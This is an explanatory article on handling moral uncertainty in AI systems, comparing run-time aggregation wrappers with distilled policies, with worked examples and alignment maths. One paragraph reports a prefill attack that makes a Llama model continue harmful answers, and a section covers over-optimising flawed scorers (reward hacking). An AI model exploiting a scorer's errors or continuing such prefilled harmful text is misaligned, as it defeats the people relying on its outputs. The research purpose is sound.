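# Moral uncertainty in AI systems: aggregating ethical theories at run time or training the verdicts into the model

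## What are the two designs, and what does a moral-uncertainty module compute?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains even when one knows all the relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) illustrate it in *Moral Uncertainty* with a woman who has £20 and knows that it would buy four bed nets and protect eight children against malaria for two years. She can still be unsure whether she must give the money away or may spend it on a meal out, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

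An AI system that advises people or acts for them has to treat lying, risk and other people's interests in some way, and its developer may doubt that any single ethical theory is right about these matters. One response is to give each theory a weight and combine the theories' judgments using an explicit rule, called the aggregation rule. The developer must then decide where in the system to put that rule.

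In one design, a separate module called the runtime wrapper applies the rule every time the system acts. The trained model, or policy, proposes responses, and the wrapper filters or re-ranks them before the user sees anything. In the other design, the developer applies the rule beforehand to a large set of cases and trains the policy on the results, so that the policy can work without the wrapper. Training a model to reproduce the output of another procedure is called distillation, and a policy trained this way is a distilled policy. Both designs can use the same arithmetic.

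### Credence and choiceworthiness

A credence is a degree of belief in an ethical theory, from 0 to 1, and the credences across the theories under consideration sum to 1. A person deliberating alone would fairly clearly use their own credences, but somebody has to supply a machine's. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, fix the credences in advance and mention that they could come from the system designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, treat a credence mainly as the share of a population that endorses the theory.

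A credence of 0.35 in deontology can mean a 35 per cent chance that deontology is true, or that 35 per cent of the public would want a machine to follow it. The formulas are the same under both readings, but the fair objections to a result differ. If a view with low credence decides the outcome, that looks undemocratic when credences measure public support, whereas when they are probabilities it may just be prudence about an unlikely but serious wrong.

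Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. Some theories only rank options, without specifying how much better one is than another. Others support an interval scale, on which the sizes of differences can be compared but the zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling every number such a theory assigns, or adding seven to each, doesn't change the theory's content. Most of the technical problems below arise from this arbitrariness.

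### Why aggregate instead of choosing

Building a single ethical theory into a system requires a degree of confidence that MacAskill and colleagues give reasons to distrust. Ethics is hard, and thoughtful, well-read people still disagree about it. They add that people are generally overconfident, citing psychological research in which subjects who claimed to be 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. That research used questions with checkable answers, so applying it to ethics is an inference, though a reasonable one. Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI, argued in MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical* that people want several incompatible things, and that in many high-stakes situations a single objective function that tries to describe their ethics is inappropriate and perhaps dangerous.

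A developer who is unsure which moral theory is right could follow the one with the highest credence instead of aggregating them, a policy that philosophers call My Favourite Theory. This takes little computation and doesn't require comparing one theory's scale with another's. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how finely the theories are divided. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, split evenly over ten variants, and 10 per cent in ethical egoism. Egoism wins because each utilitarian variant has only 9 per cent. In an AI system, splitting one entry in a configuration file into ten could therefore make the system follow a view that almost nobody involved believes.

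My Favourite Option repairs this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, whichever theories permit it, but it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters morally. One treatment is permissible if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does. A second is extremely wrong if it does not matter and permissible if it does. A third is slightly wrong on either view. Susan is certain that the third treatment is wrong, yet it seems to be the one a conscientious person would choose, because each of the others has an even chance of being extremely wrong. If that judgment is sound, the right choice under uncertainty may be an option that no theory favours, which a method limited to the theories' favourites cannot select.

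### An example, and the basic rule

A carer asks an assistant what to tell an ill parent whose pet has died. Option A is to lie and say the pet is fine. Option B is to tell the truth bluntly. Option C is to say, truthfully and gently, that there is sad news about the pet and that they can talk it through when the parent feels up to it. The developer has credence in three theories: utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on wellbeing; deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions, such as the one on lying; and care ethics, which judges them by what the relationship and the dependent person's needs require. All the credences and scores are invented to show the arithmetic.

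| Option | Utilitarianism (0.45) | Deontology (0.35) | Care ethics (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lie | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| B: blunt truth | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| C: truthful, gentle deferral | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend as the default is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. Write cᵢ for the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(a) for the choiceworthiness of option a on that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of a is then the credence-weighted average:

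EC(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ · CWᵢ(a)

The lie (A) scores 0.45 × 8 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 7 = 5.00, the blunt truth (B) 5.25 and the gentle deferral (C) 7.75, so the verdict, or what the rule returns for the case, is C. My Favourite Theory would have returned the lie, because utilitarianism has the highest credence and scores the lie highest. My Favourite Option would have returned the lie too. C ranks first only under care ethics, which has the lowest credence of the three theories, but it wins here because no theory gives it a low score.

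The main argument for MEC is an analogy with factual uncertainty. When facts are uncertain, the standard advice is to maximise expected utility, and it seems arbitrary to switch methods merely because the uncertain proposition is moral. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a woman who is unsure whether chickens are persons and cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what personhood requires. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

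### When the scales do not match

The analogy assumes that a point of choiceworthiness is worth the same on every theory. Ecoffet and Lehman warn that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second will get far too much weight. In the carer example, multiplying every deontological score by five changes the column to 0, 50, 40. Deontology still ranks the options the same way, and the ratios of the gaps between its scores are unchanged. But the totals become 5.00 for A, 19.25 for B and 18.95 for C, so the assistant now recommends the blunt truth.

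Two theories can agree on a comparison without sharing a fixed unit of value. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, a view that gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Both views hold that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but the ratio between their units changes with the patients' age. If prioritarian value is modelled as the square root of years lived, and a drug adds nine years of life, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units for sixteen-year-olds and roughly 18 for sixty-four-year-olds. MacAskill and colleagues still think many comparisons between theories are meaningful, based on intuition and arguments about particular versions of the theories, but they accept that sometimes there may be no common unit.

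For theories that give only rankings, they recommend a rule from voting theory, the Borda rule, with each theory's ballot weighted by its credence:

Borda(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ · (number of options ranked below a on theory i − number ranked above a)

In the example, utilitarianism ranks the options A, C, B, so A gets +2, C gets 0 and B gets −2. Deontology ranks them B, C, A, and care ethics ranks them C, A, B. The weighted sums are 0.20 for A, −0.60 for B and 0.40 for C. One argument for Borda over other voting methods is that if a developer raises the credence in one theory and lowers the others in proportion, the combined ranking never gets worse by that theory's standards. Voting theorists usually prefer methods that elect any option that beats every other one head-to-head, but those methods can lack this property.

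Borda ignores the sizes of the gaps between options' scores, so it loses information when a theory supplies them. For theories with interval scales but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting, which subtracts the mean from each theory's scores, divides by their standard deviation, and then takes the weighted sum.

V(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ · (CWᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of theory i's scores over the options, and the resulting quantities are z-scores. The aim, which the book calls "equal say," is to give two theories with the same credence the same influence, whatever units their scores came in.

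| Option | MEC | Weighted Borda | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lie | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| B: blunt truth | 5.25 | −0.60 | −0.57 |
| C: truthful, gentle deferral | 7.75 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

All the rules put C first, but they disagree about second place. The deontological scores run from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 4.3, exactly twice that of the utilitarian scores. Under MEC, deontology therefore affects the totals more than utilitarianism does, despite its lower credence, and puts B ahead of A. Variance voting removes the difference in spread, which puts A ahead of B. This corrects the result if somebody just used more of the scale for deontology, but distorts it if deontology really holds that more is at stake in this conversation.

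Scoring every theory from 0 to 10 does not solve the problem either. Giving each theory's best possible option a 10 and its worst a 0 is close to the philosopher Ted Lockhart's proposal to equalise the theories' ranges. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort all options into just two categories. Every lie may score 0 on an absolutist view, while on a bounded form of utilitarianism a 0 might mean ten billion people living in agony. Lying to a murderer at the door would then count as heavily as that agony, so even a tiny credence in absolutism would be enough to rule out the lie.

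Variance voting does not specify what to compute the variance over. The table above normalises within a single case, which gives a theory the same spread in a trivial case as in a grave one. Ecoffet and Lehman, whose agents act over many steps, instead average the variance over all the states the agent can meet, so a theory has more weight when more is at stake according to that theory. Adding an option or splitting one in two also changes Borda and variance scores, which matters a good deal for distillation.

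### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord take a different approach, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. They describe a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain, trade votes across issues and propose compromises before they vote. Under the voting method that Newberry and Ord tentatively favour, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so a minority always has something to bargain with. In the carer example there would be 45 utilitarian delegates, 35 deontologists and 20 from care ethics. If everyone voted for their favourite, the result would be a lottery with a 45 per cent chance of the lie, 35 per cent of the blunt truth and 20 per cent of the deferral. By each theory's own scores, that lottery is worth less than a guarantee of C (6.05 against 7 for the utilitarians, 5.10 against 8 for the deontologists,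 5.65 against 9 for care ethics), so all three delegations have a reason to agree on C in advance. An online AI safety textbook, in its section *Moral Uncertainty*, suggests that AI systems could simulate such a parliament, and lists adaptability, compromise and transparency as possible advantages over hard-coded values. This would be difficult for an engineer because bargaining is much less well specified than a weighted sum, and Newberry and Ord themselves describe the parliament as a family of possible solutions.

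### Extreme views with little credence

Even if every theory used the same unit, MEC would let a theory with very little credence decide the outcome if its numbers were large enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a small firefighting robot can deal with only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person. Four people live in the left room, and there is an even chance that they are still inside. The robot's designers have 0.99 credence in utilitarianism, which scores left at −1 and right at −2. They have 0.01 credence in deontology, which treats the visible person as an absolute obligation and scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right even though the theory with 0.99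 credence favours left.

Infinite values make things worse. MacAskill and colleagues consider a man who could save ten lives by telling a lie and who has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. MEC forbids the lie however small that credence becomes. But he should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which *failing* to save the ten is infinitely wrong, which makes the expected value of not lying minus infinity as well. If he also has a little credence in theories on which each option is infinitely right, neither option has a defined expected value, and MEC cannot recommend either.

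How much this should worry a developer is debatable. MacAskill and colleagues reply that ordinary decision theory has the same problem, because a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven would outweigh everything else, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. They add that one could treat absolutist theories as mere rankings and use Borda, which would remove the enormous numbers that cause the problem. Szabo and colleagues, who read credences as levels of support in society, think fanaticism defeats the purpose of including several perspectives. They prove that MEC is maximally fanatical on their formal definition, and propose replacing the weighted mean with a trimmed mean, which drops extreme scores before averaging, or with a weighted median, which they prove is not fanatical at all.

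With only two theories of unequal credence, however, the median always follows the one with more credence. If a theory with 0.49 credence held that an option was catastrophic, the verdict would not change. This is the same insensitivity to stakes that counted against My Favourite Option. Variance voting would also send the robot left, but Szabo and colleagues reject normalising here because they think the difference in magnitude reflects a real difference in moral force. The dispute is therefore about whether −10,000 reflects the actual stakes or only someone's choice of numbers. A developer who caps every score at 10 will rarely meet the problem, but only because the cap misrepresents what an absolutist believes.

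### The wrapper, step by step

Suppose the developer has chosen theories, credences and a rule, and puts them in a wrapper. When the carer types her question, the policy generates several replies instead of one. These form the candidate set, from which the wrapper can choose. A language model can produce them by answering the same prompt repeatedly, but some procedure then has to merge the near-duplicates.

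An evaluator then scores each candidate under each theory, which gives nine scores for three candidates and three theories. The evaluator might be a set of hand-written rules, a trained scoring model, or a language model with a separate instruction for each theory. Whatever its form, it has to estimate facts as well as apply the theories, since the utilitarian score for the lie depends on how likely the parent is to find out. Much of the design's difficult judgment is in this step, and the literature on aggregation provides relatively little guidance on it. Szabo and colleagues, for instance, say they are agnostic about where the scores come from.

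Next the module combines the scores with the credences, which need not be the same every time. Szabo and Modgil propose adjusting the credences "on the fly" to suit the context. For example, a system with too little time or computing power to predict consequences would discount the utilitarian score of any option whose value depends on such predictions. They show that if the discount differs between options, the combined ranking can put option B above option A even when every theory ranks A above B. They regard this as related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup vanishes or reverses in the pooled data, and they do not think it necessarily counts against the adjustment. Others may think a module is flawed if its ranking contradicts one that all the theories share.

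Finally, the system acts on the result. In the simplest case it sends the top-ranked reply, here C. It can also return a candidate to the policy with a note on where it scored badly (the blunt truth gets 2 under care ethics), then score the new draft. It can block every candidate, or refer the case to a person. Blocking requires more than a ranking, because some candidate always ranks first, even when all of them are very bad. A developer who trusts the MEC scale can set a minimum score, such as 4, and block anything below it. This doesn't work with Borda or variance scores, because they average to zero over the candidates however good or bad the candidates are.

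A wrapper could refer a case to a human whenever the margin between the best two options is below 1. Here C leads B by 2.50, so the wrapper would not refer the case. If the policy had proposed only the lie and the blunt truth, B would have led A by 0.25, and the wrapper would have referred it. The wrapper could not have recommended the gentle deferral, because the policy would not have proposed it.

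### Distillation, step by step

Distillation does the module's work before release. The developer first collects many cases of the kind the assistant is likely to meet, including the carer's question and others about promises, confidences and unwelcome diagnoses. Each case has a set of possible responses. People or an evaluator of the kind described above can judge these responses. Szabo and Modgil describe a pipeline that elicits people's ethical preferences in simulated scenarios, infers reward functions that would explain them, aggregates the functions, and uses the result as the agent's own reward.

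The developer then runs the aggregation rule over the whole collection and stores the verdicts. The amount of detail stored can vary. For the carer, the verdict might be just "C", or the ranking C, B, A, or the three totals 7.75, 5.25 and 5.00.

Training can use these in several ways. In imitation learning, the policy receives the question together with the text of the winning reply, and training makes that text more probable. Preference learning uses pairs: C over B, C over A, B over A. Training then raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, so the policy also gets some information about the losing options. In reinforcement learning the policy writes its own reply, the module scores it, and the score serves as a reward that training pushes upwards. Ecoffet and Lehman write the reward for this case as

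R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ · Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

where s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the situation that follows, Cᵢ the credence in theory i and Wᵢ its choiceworthiness. This is the MEC formula again, now attached to each step of an agent's behaviour. An agent that maximises the sum of such rewards over time weighs what its actions lead to later on, as well as the choice in front of it.

After training, the developer ships the policy alone. When the carer asks her question, the policy writes one reply, which resembles C if the training has worked. This saves computation because the policy replies without generating rival drafts or scoring them under the three theories. The credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 affect the reply only through the training data. Suppose the parent has dementia and asks about the pet every morning, having forgotten the previous day's answer, and no training case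 resembled this. A wrapper would have its evaluator score the candidates afresh, well or badly, and apply the credences to the new scores, whereas the distilled policy would have to extrapolate from its training cases.

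## When would the two designs behave the same?

A distilled policy would give each reply with exactly the same probability as a wrapped policy if training reached its optimum, the wrapper had an unlimited supply of candidates, and both used the same score. Real systems meet none of these conditions, but the ideal case provides a common target for measuring how far each design falls short.

### The shared optimum

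Take a single prompt. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy, before any moral training, gives reply y, and V(y) for that reply's aggregated score, such as its MEC total. Developers rarely train a policy to maximise V alone, because that can damage abilities the policy already has. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that training looks for the policy p that maximises

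J(p) = Σ p(y) · V(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p₀. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as p favours replies that p₀ rarely gives. The number β sets the price of each unit of divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, place this trade-off at the core of most methods for aligning language models, and they state its solution:

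p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(V(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(y) · exp(V(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives V(y) = β · log[p*(y)/p₀(y)] + β · log Z. If we put this in place of V in the first formula, the p₀ terms cancel and leave

J(p) = β · log Z − β · Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / p*(y)]

The first term is the same for every p. The second is β times the divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the only optimal policy.

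A wrapper can produce the same distribution without training by using rejection sampling. It draws a reply from the starting policy and keeps it with probability exp((V(y) − M)/β), where M is the highest score any reply can get. If it rejects the reply, it draws again. The replies it keeps appear in proportion to p₀(y) · exp(V(y)/β), so their distribution is p*.

In the carer example, suppose the starting policy lies (A) 60 per cent of the time, tells the blunt truth (B) 38 per cent and defers gently (C) 2 per cent. Their MEC totals were 5.00, 5.25 and 7.75. With β = 0.5, and after subtracting A's total from each score, the weights are 0.60 for A, 0.38 × e^0.5 = 0.63 for B and 0.02 × e^5.5 = 4.89 for C. C's share of the total weight is therefore about 80 per cent. With β = 1, it is about 22 per cent.

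| Reply | Score V | Starting policy | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lie | 5.00 | 60% | 43% | 10% | 2% |
| B: blunt truth | 5.25 | 38% | 35% | 10% | 83% |
| C: truthful, gentle deferral | 7.75 | 2% | 22% | 80% | 15% |

At β = 1 the lie is still the most likely reply, although it has the lowest score. The optimal policy ranks replies by V(y) + β · log p₀(y), so the starting policy's tendencies count much like another ethical theory with weight β. A developer who chooses the credences carefully but leaves β at a default value has therefore made a moral choice without noticing it.

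The right value of β also depends on the aggregation rule, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Weighted Borda scored the three replies 0.20, −0.60 and 0.40, and with those scores β = 0.5 would raise C only to about 4 per cent.

The derivation also assumes that each reply has a fixed score, but a reply's Borda score depends on the other candidates. The lie scores 0.20 when all three replies are candidates and 0.30 when C is missing. A Borda wrapper and a policy trained on Borda scores therefore optimise different objectives unless the developer scores every reply against one fixed reference set. Variance voting has the same problem when the developer normalises over the candidates. MEC avoids it as long as the evaluator scores each reply separately.

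### Best-of-n and its distillation

Rejection sampling can take a long time. With β = 0.5, the carer's wrapper would need about 40 draws on average before keeping one, even if it could use the highest available score, 7.75, as its upper bound. If it had to use 10, the maximum possible score, it would need about 3,600. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, point out that the number of draws required can grow exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β. Re-weighting each word as the policy writes it would also take a lot of computation. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) with exactly the right probability would mean summing over every way the reply could continue.

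Most wrappers would therefore use a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and sends the one with the highest score. This doesn't sample from p*. Beirami and colleagues give its exact probabilities for a finite set of possible replies with no tied scores. The chance of sending reply y is aⁿ − bⁿ, where a is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y and b is the chance that it scores lower. For the blunt truth with eight draws, that is 0.98⁸ − 0.60⁸, or about 83 per cent.

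So the best-of-8 wrapper gives the parent the blunt answer five times out of six, because that answer scores 0.25 points higher than the lie. MEC preserves the sizes of the differences between scores, but best-of-n uses only their order, so the wrapper's last step discards the sizes. As a result, best-of-8 has a lower average score than the optimum at β = 1 (5.62 against 5.70) and diverges more from the starting policy (0.90 against 0.36).

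The theoretical literature finds best-of-n close to optimal, but it mostly measures the win rate, which is how often a reply from the new policy outscores one from the starting policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n+1). They also show that log n − (n−1)/n, which many researchers had quoted as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. For the carer's eight draws, the bound is 1.20 and the true value is 0.90. The win rate ignores how much better the winning reply scores, so a policy can be nearly optimal by that measure and still miss much of what MEC was meant to capture.

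Soft best-of-n takes the sizes of score differences into account again. It draws n replies and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(V(y)/β), and its distribution approaches p* as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which picks the highest-scoring reply but draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its divergence exceeds the optimum's by at most 0.007 for the same average score. But a developer gets evenly spread scores by replacing each score with its percentile, which again discards the sizes of the differences.

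Developers can also train a policy to imitate best-of-n with a single draw, as Sessa and colleagues do with BOND (best-of-n distillation). Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *InfAlign* that BOND's objective is the formula for J with V replaced by the logarithm of the reply's percentile among the starting policy's replies. A policy distilled from the carer's best-of-8 wrapper would learn to be blunt 83 per cent of the time, the same rate as the wrapper.

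One advantage of distillation here is that the developer can repeat it. If training were perfect, the first round would raise the probability of C from 2 to 15 per cent. Best-of-8 on the new policy would then pick C about 73 per cent of the time, the same rate as best-of-64 on the original policy, and a second round of training could teach the model to produce C at that rate without best-of-8.

### Options the policy rarely proposes

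If each draw has a 2 per cent chance of producing the gentle deferral, it appears at least once among eight candidates about 15 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁸). Raising that chance to 90 per cent would take 114 draws, and better scoring or softer selection can't raise it.

Theorists call this the problem of coverage. Huang and colleagues measure it by dividing the ideal policy's probability of giving each reply by the starting policy's, then averaging this ratio over the ideal policy's replies. For a policy that always gives the gentle deferral, the ratio is 1/0.02, or 50. They prove that, in the worst case, any run-time method's average true score falls short of the ideal policy's by at least a quarter of the square root of this number, multiplied by the scoring model's typical error. With a typical error of half a point, that is about 0.9 points, however many replies the wrapper draws.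 This happens because the scoring model can be badly wrong about rare replies while its average error stays small.

The limit also appears in tests, although these involve safety scoring rather than ethical theories. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) attacked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by giving it the opening words of a harmful answer to continue. The attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time without a wrapper and 34 per cent of the time when a separate scoring model chose the best of 64 replies. Their own method changes what the model proposes by inserting a token, chosen using the scoring model's gradients, where the model is uncertain about the next one. Such a wrapper can escape some of the limits of passive selection, but it needs access to the policy's internal generation process.

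Distillation also has poor coverage if its training data consist only of the starting policy's own replies. But the developer can draw 500 replies per case during training, which would be far too slow in live use, or ask a person to write the gentle deferral.

### What training falls short of

The derivation chooses the best distribution for each prompt separately, but a network must use the same finite set of parameters for every prompt. Beirami and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that developers can in practice only optimise the average over a set of training prompts. A small model may be unable to represent verdicts that depend on fine distinctions. Nothing trains the policy to approach p* on prompts unlike the training cases.

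Optimisation can also stop early, and the algebra helps explain why. A policy p falls short of the maximum objective by exactly β times its divergence from p*. Suppose that training with β = 0.5 leaves C at 60 per cent instead of 80, with A and B at 20 per cent each. The objective has then risen from 5.15 to within 0.05 points of its maximum of 5.91, so further training can add little, even though a carer would notice the difference in behaviour.

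The evidence on how large these errors are in practice is mixed. Balashankar and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which they treated as near-optimal for win rate. Reinforcement learning came close to best-of-n only after they replaced raw scores with percentiles computed from 100 sample replies per prompt.

In the closest thing to a direct comparison, the two designs performed fairly similarly when given a shared objective, but not equally well. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) combines a helpfulness score r and a harm score c into r − λc, choosing λ so that average harm stays within a budget. This weighted sum resembles maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) in form, but it involves no moral theories or credences. The paper takes its constrained objective from Safe RLHF, a fine-tuning method,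 and applies it at run time. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 test prompts, Safe RLHF achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The run-time method, a best-of-n wrapper, was roughly level with SafeDPO, a simpler fine-tuning method with the same purpose as Safe RLHF.

How similar the two designs look also depends on which model rates them. When Chittepu and colleagues varied λ in the wrapper, GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed, but those of the specialised scoring models changed clearly. They attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same quality (its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the specialised models). That seems plausible, and if so, a general-purpose model could also miss differences between a wrapper and a distilled policy when checking whether they agree on several moral theories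 at once.

### Over-optimising the score

So far we have assumed that V is correct, but an evaluator only estimates it and will sometimes overrate a reply. For instance, it might give nine points under care ethics to a message that is merely full of affectionate phrases. The more candidates a wrapper compares, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because of such an error. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Training a policy on the same score also pushes it towards replies that the evaluator overrates.

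Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this over-optimisation in 2022. In their set-up, one fixed scoring model stands in for the truth, and smaller "proxy" models learn from its judgments. When researchers optimise against a proxy, the true score typically rises and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues used this design to study run-time selection, with 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts, and found the same rise and fall in some of their runs. They also prove that, for a family of methods including best-of-n, the expected true score can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. In a synthetic test, the proxy was right except about the top 5 per cent of replies, whose order it reversed. Even then, with 50 or more candidates, a well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved a true score about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n.

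The tuning procedure needs a sample of true scores to find the turning point. A developer working on moral verdicts could partly meet this need by paying specialists in each theory to score a few hundred replies carefully, which would expose the evaluator's mistakes in applying the theories. But no such sample exists for checking whether the theories or the credences are right.

Huang and colleagues show how much the quality of the score matters. They had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer school mathematics problems and selected the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers, a method called best-of-n. Compared with taking a single answer, this lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent with a weak scoring model and raised it by 13.1 per cent with a stronger one. To prevent such losses, they replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability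 of rare replies more heavily. In theory, drawing more candidates then can't lower the result below a fixed level. With the weak scorer, accuracy was about the same as for a single answer, although many of the differences from best-of-n in their wider set of tests were not statistically significant. The new penalty has a different optimum from p*, so a wrapper that used it would match a policy trained with the chi-squared penalty, not one trained with the usual KL penalty.

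Although both designs can over-optimise, the mistake is easier to correct in a wrapper. A developer who finds that 64 candidates is too many can change the number to 16 the same day, whereas one who has trained a policy too hard on a flawed score has to return to an earlier version or train the policy further.

### Tasks with several steps

A different problem arises when an agent acts over many steps, because a wrapper that scores only the next step can choose an action that leads to worse options later. Suppose an agent manages the parent's home care and has orders to reduce the cost. Keeping the present agency scores 5 at each step, while cancelling it and applying to a cheaper one scores 6 at the first step. The cheaper agency then turns out to require a false declaration that the parent does not have dementia. The wrapper blocks the declaration, so the parent is left without help, which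 scores 1. The wrapper therefore gets 7 points over the two steps, when keeping the present agency would have scored 10.

Each of the wrapper's decisions was right by its own scores, but the wrapper couldn't plan around a refusal that it would make later. A policy trained to maximise the sum of the scores over time, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's formulation, could learn to keep the agency if its training cases included the second step.

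In principle, a wrapper can do as well if its score at each step includes a forecast of what follows. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) works this out for diffusion models, which make an image or a protein design by removing noise over many steps. To sample from the equivalent of p*, a run-time method has to multiply the probabilities at each step by the exponential of a "soft value function", which predicts the final score from an intermediate state. Run-time methods differ mainly in how they approximate this function.

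For the home-care agent, the forecast must also account for the wrapper's behaviour. A forecast based on how the policy acts without the wrapper might include the agent signing the declaration and the new carers arriving on Monday.

Chittepu and colleagues tested wrappers that intervene token by token and found some support for looking ahead. The strongest wrapper used a model trained to predict the final score of an unfinished reply. One of those that did badly used a scorer meant for complete replies on unfinished ones. The wrappers looked ahead only within single replies, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

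### Training a policy for the wrapper it will have

A developer can combine the two designs by training a policy and putting a wrapper around it. Balashankar and colleagues show that standard training then optimizes the wrong quantity. It improves the average reply, but if the wrapper picks the best of four replies, only the quality of the best one matters. A policy that sometimes produces an excellent reply and sometimes a poor one may do better than one that is reliably decent.

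InfAlign handles this by changing the score and leaving the training algorithm alone. It first replaces each reply's raw score with the share of the starting policy's replies that it beats, counting ties as half. It then applies a function chosen to suit the wrapper and trains as usual on the result. For best-of-4, e^(10u) worked well in the paper's experiments, where u is that share, from 0 to 1. This function is nearly flat for most replies and rises steeply for the best ones. For an attacker who instead asks repeatedly and keeps the worst answer, the paper used a function that is steepest for the worst replies.

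In tests on dialogue and summarisation data, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3 per cent higher than the best existing method's for helpful replies and up to 8 per cent higher for summaries. A larger model judged the outputs, and its judgements matched human preferences about 77 per cent of the time. As in the other experiments here, the scores measured general quality, not moral choiceworthiness.

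For the carer's three replies, the percentile step gives the lie 0.30, the blunt truth 0.79 and the gentle deferral 0.99. The deferral's lead over the blunt truth is now less than half the blunt truth's lead over the lie, whereas under MEC it was ten times as large. The exponential step turns these percentiles into roughly 20, 2,700 and 19,900, which puts the deferral far ahead again. It is far ahead because it is the rarest and highest-ranked reply, and the numbers would be the same if its MEC total had been 5.30.

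## What is lost when only the aggregated verdict is trained in?

The carer's wrapper picks the gentle deferral using nine theory scores and three credences. A distilled policy learns only from what the developer includes from this calculation in the training data, which may be just the letter of the chosen option, C.

### Four training targets

The developer can train the policy on the winning option, the aggregated scores, each theory's scores, or each theory's scores together with the credences.

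| Training target | Data for the carer's case | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Winning option | C | How close the decision was, and who disagreed |
| Aggregated scores | 5.00, 5.25, 7.75 | Which theories disagreed, and how strongly |
| Each theory's scores | The nine scores | How much each theory should count |
| Each theory's scores and the credences | The nine scores, with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 | The evaluator's reasons for the scores |

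C wins by 2.50 when all three replies are available, and B wins by only 0.25 when C is missing, but the training labels record only which reply won. A policy trained on these labels has no data for learning the wrapper's rule of referring close cases to a person. It might still be uncertain about close cases, because small changes in the facts flip the label and make it hard to predict. But it would also be uncertain about unfamiliar cases in which one option is far better, so its uncertainty would not reliably indicate a small margin.

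Aggregated scores preserve the margin between options but hide what is at stake. In a trivial choice between writing "passed away" and "died", all three theories might give the euphemism 5.00 and the plain word 5.25. Those are also the totals for the lie and the blunt truth, although deontology puts the lie and the blunt truth ten points apart. The credence-weighted standard deviation of the theories' scores shows the difference, at 3.7 for the lie, 3.5 for the blunt truth, 0.8 for the gentle deferral and zero for either choice of word. Knowing which theory disagrees with the verdict can also help an assistant decide what to do next. If it did tell the lie, the deontological score of 0 would be a reason to correct it later, which the total of 5.00 doesn't show.

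A policy trained on all nine scores can predict that the lie will score badly under deontology, but the scores alone don't determine a reply. The developer must either combine the predictions in a separate step, which amounts to a wrapper with an evaluator that needs less compute, or include the credences in training.

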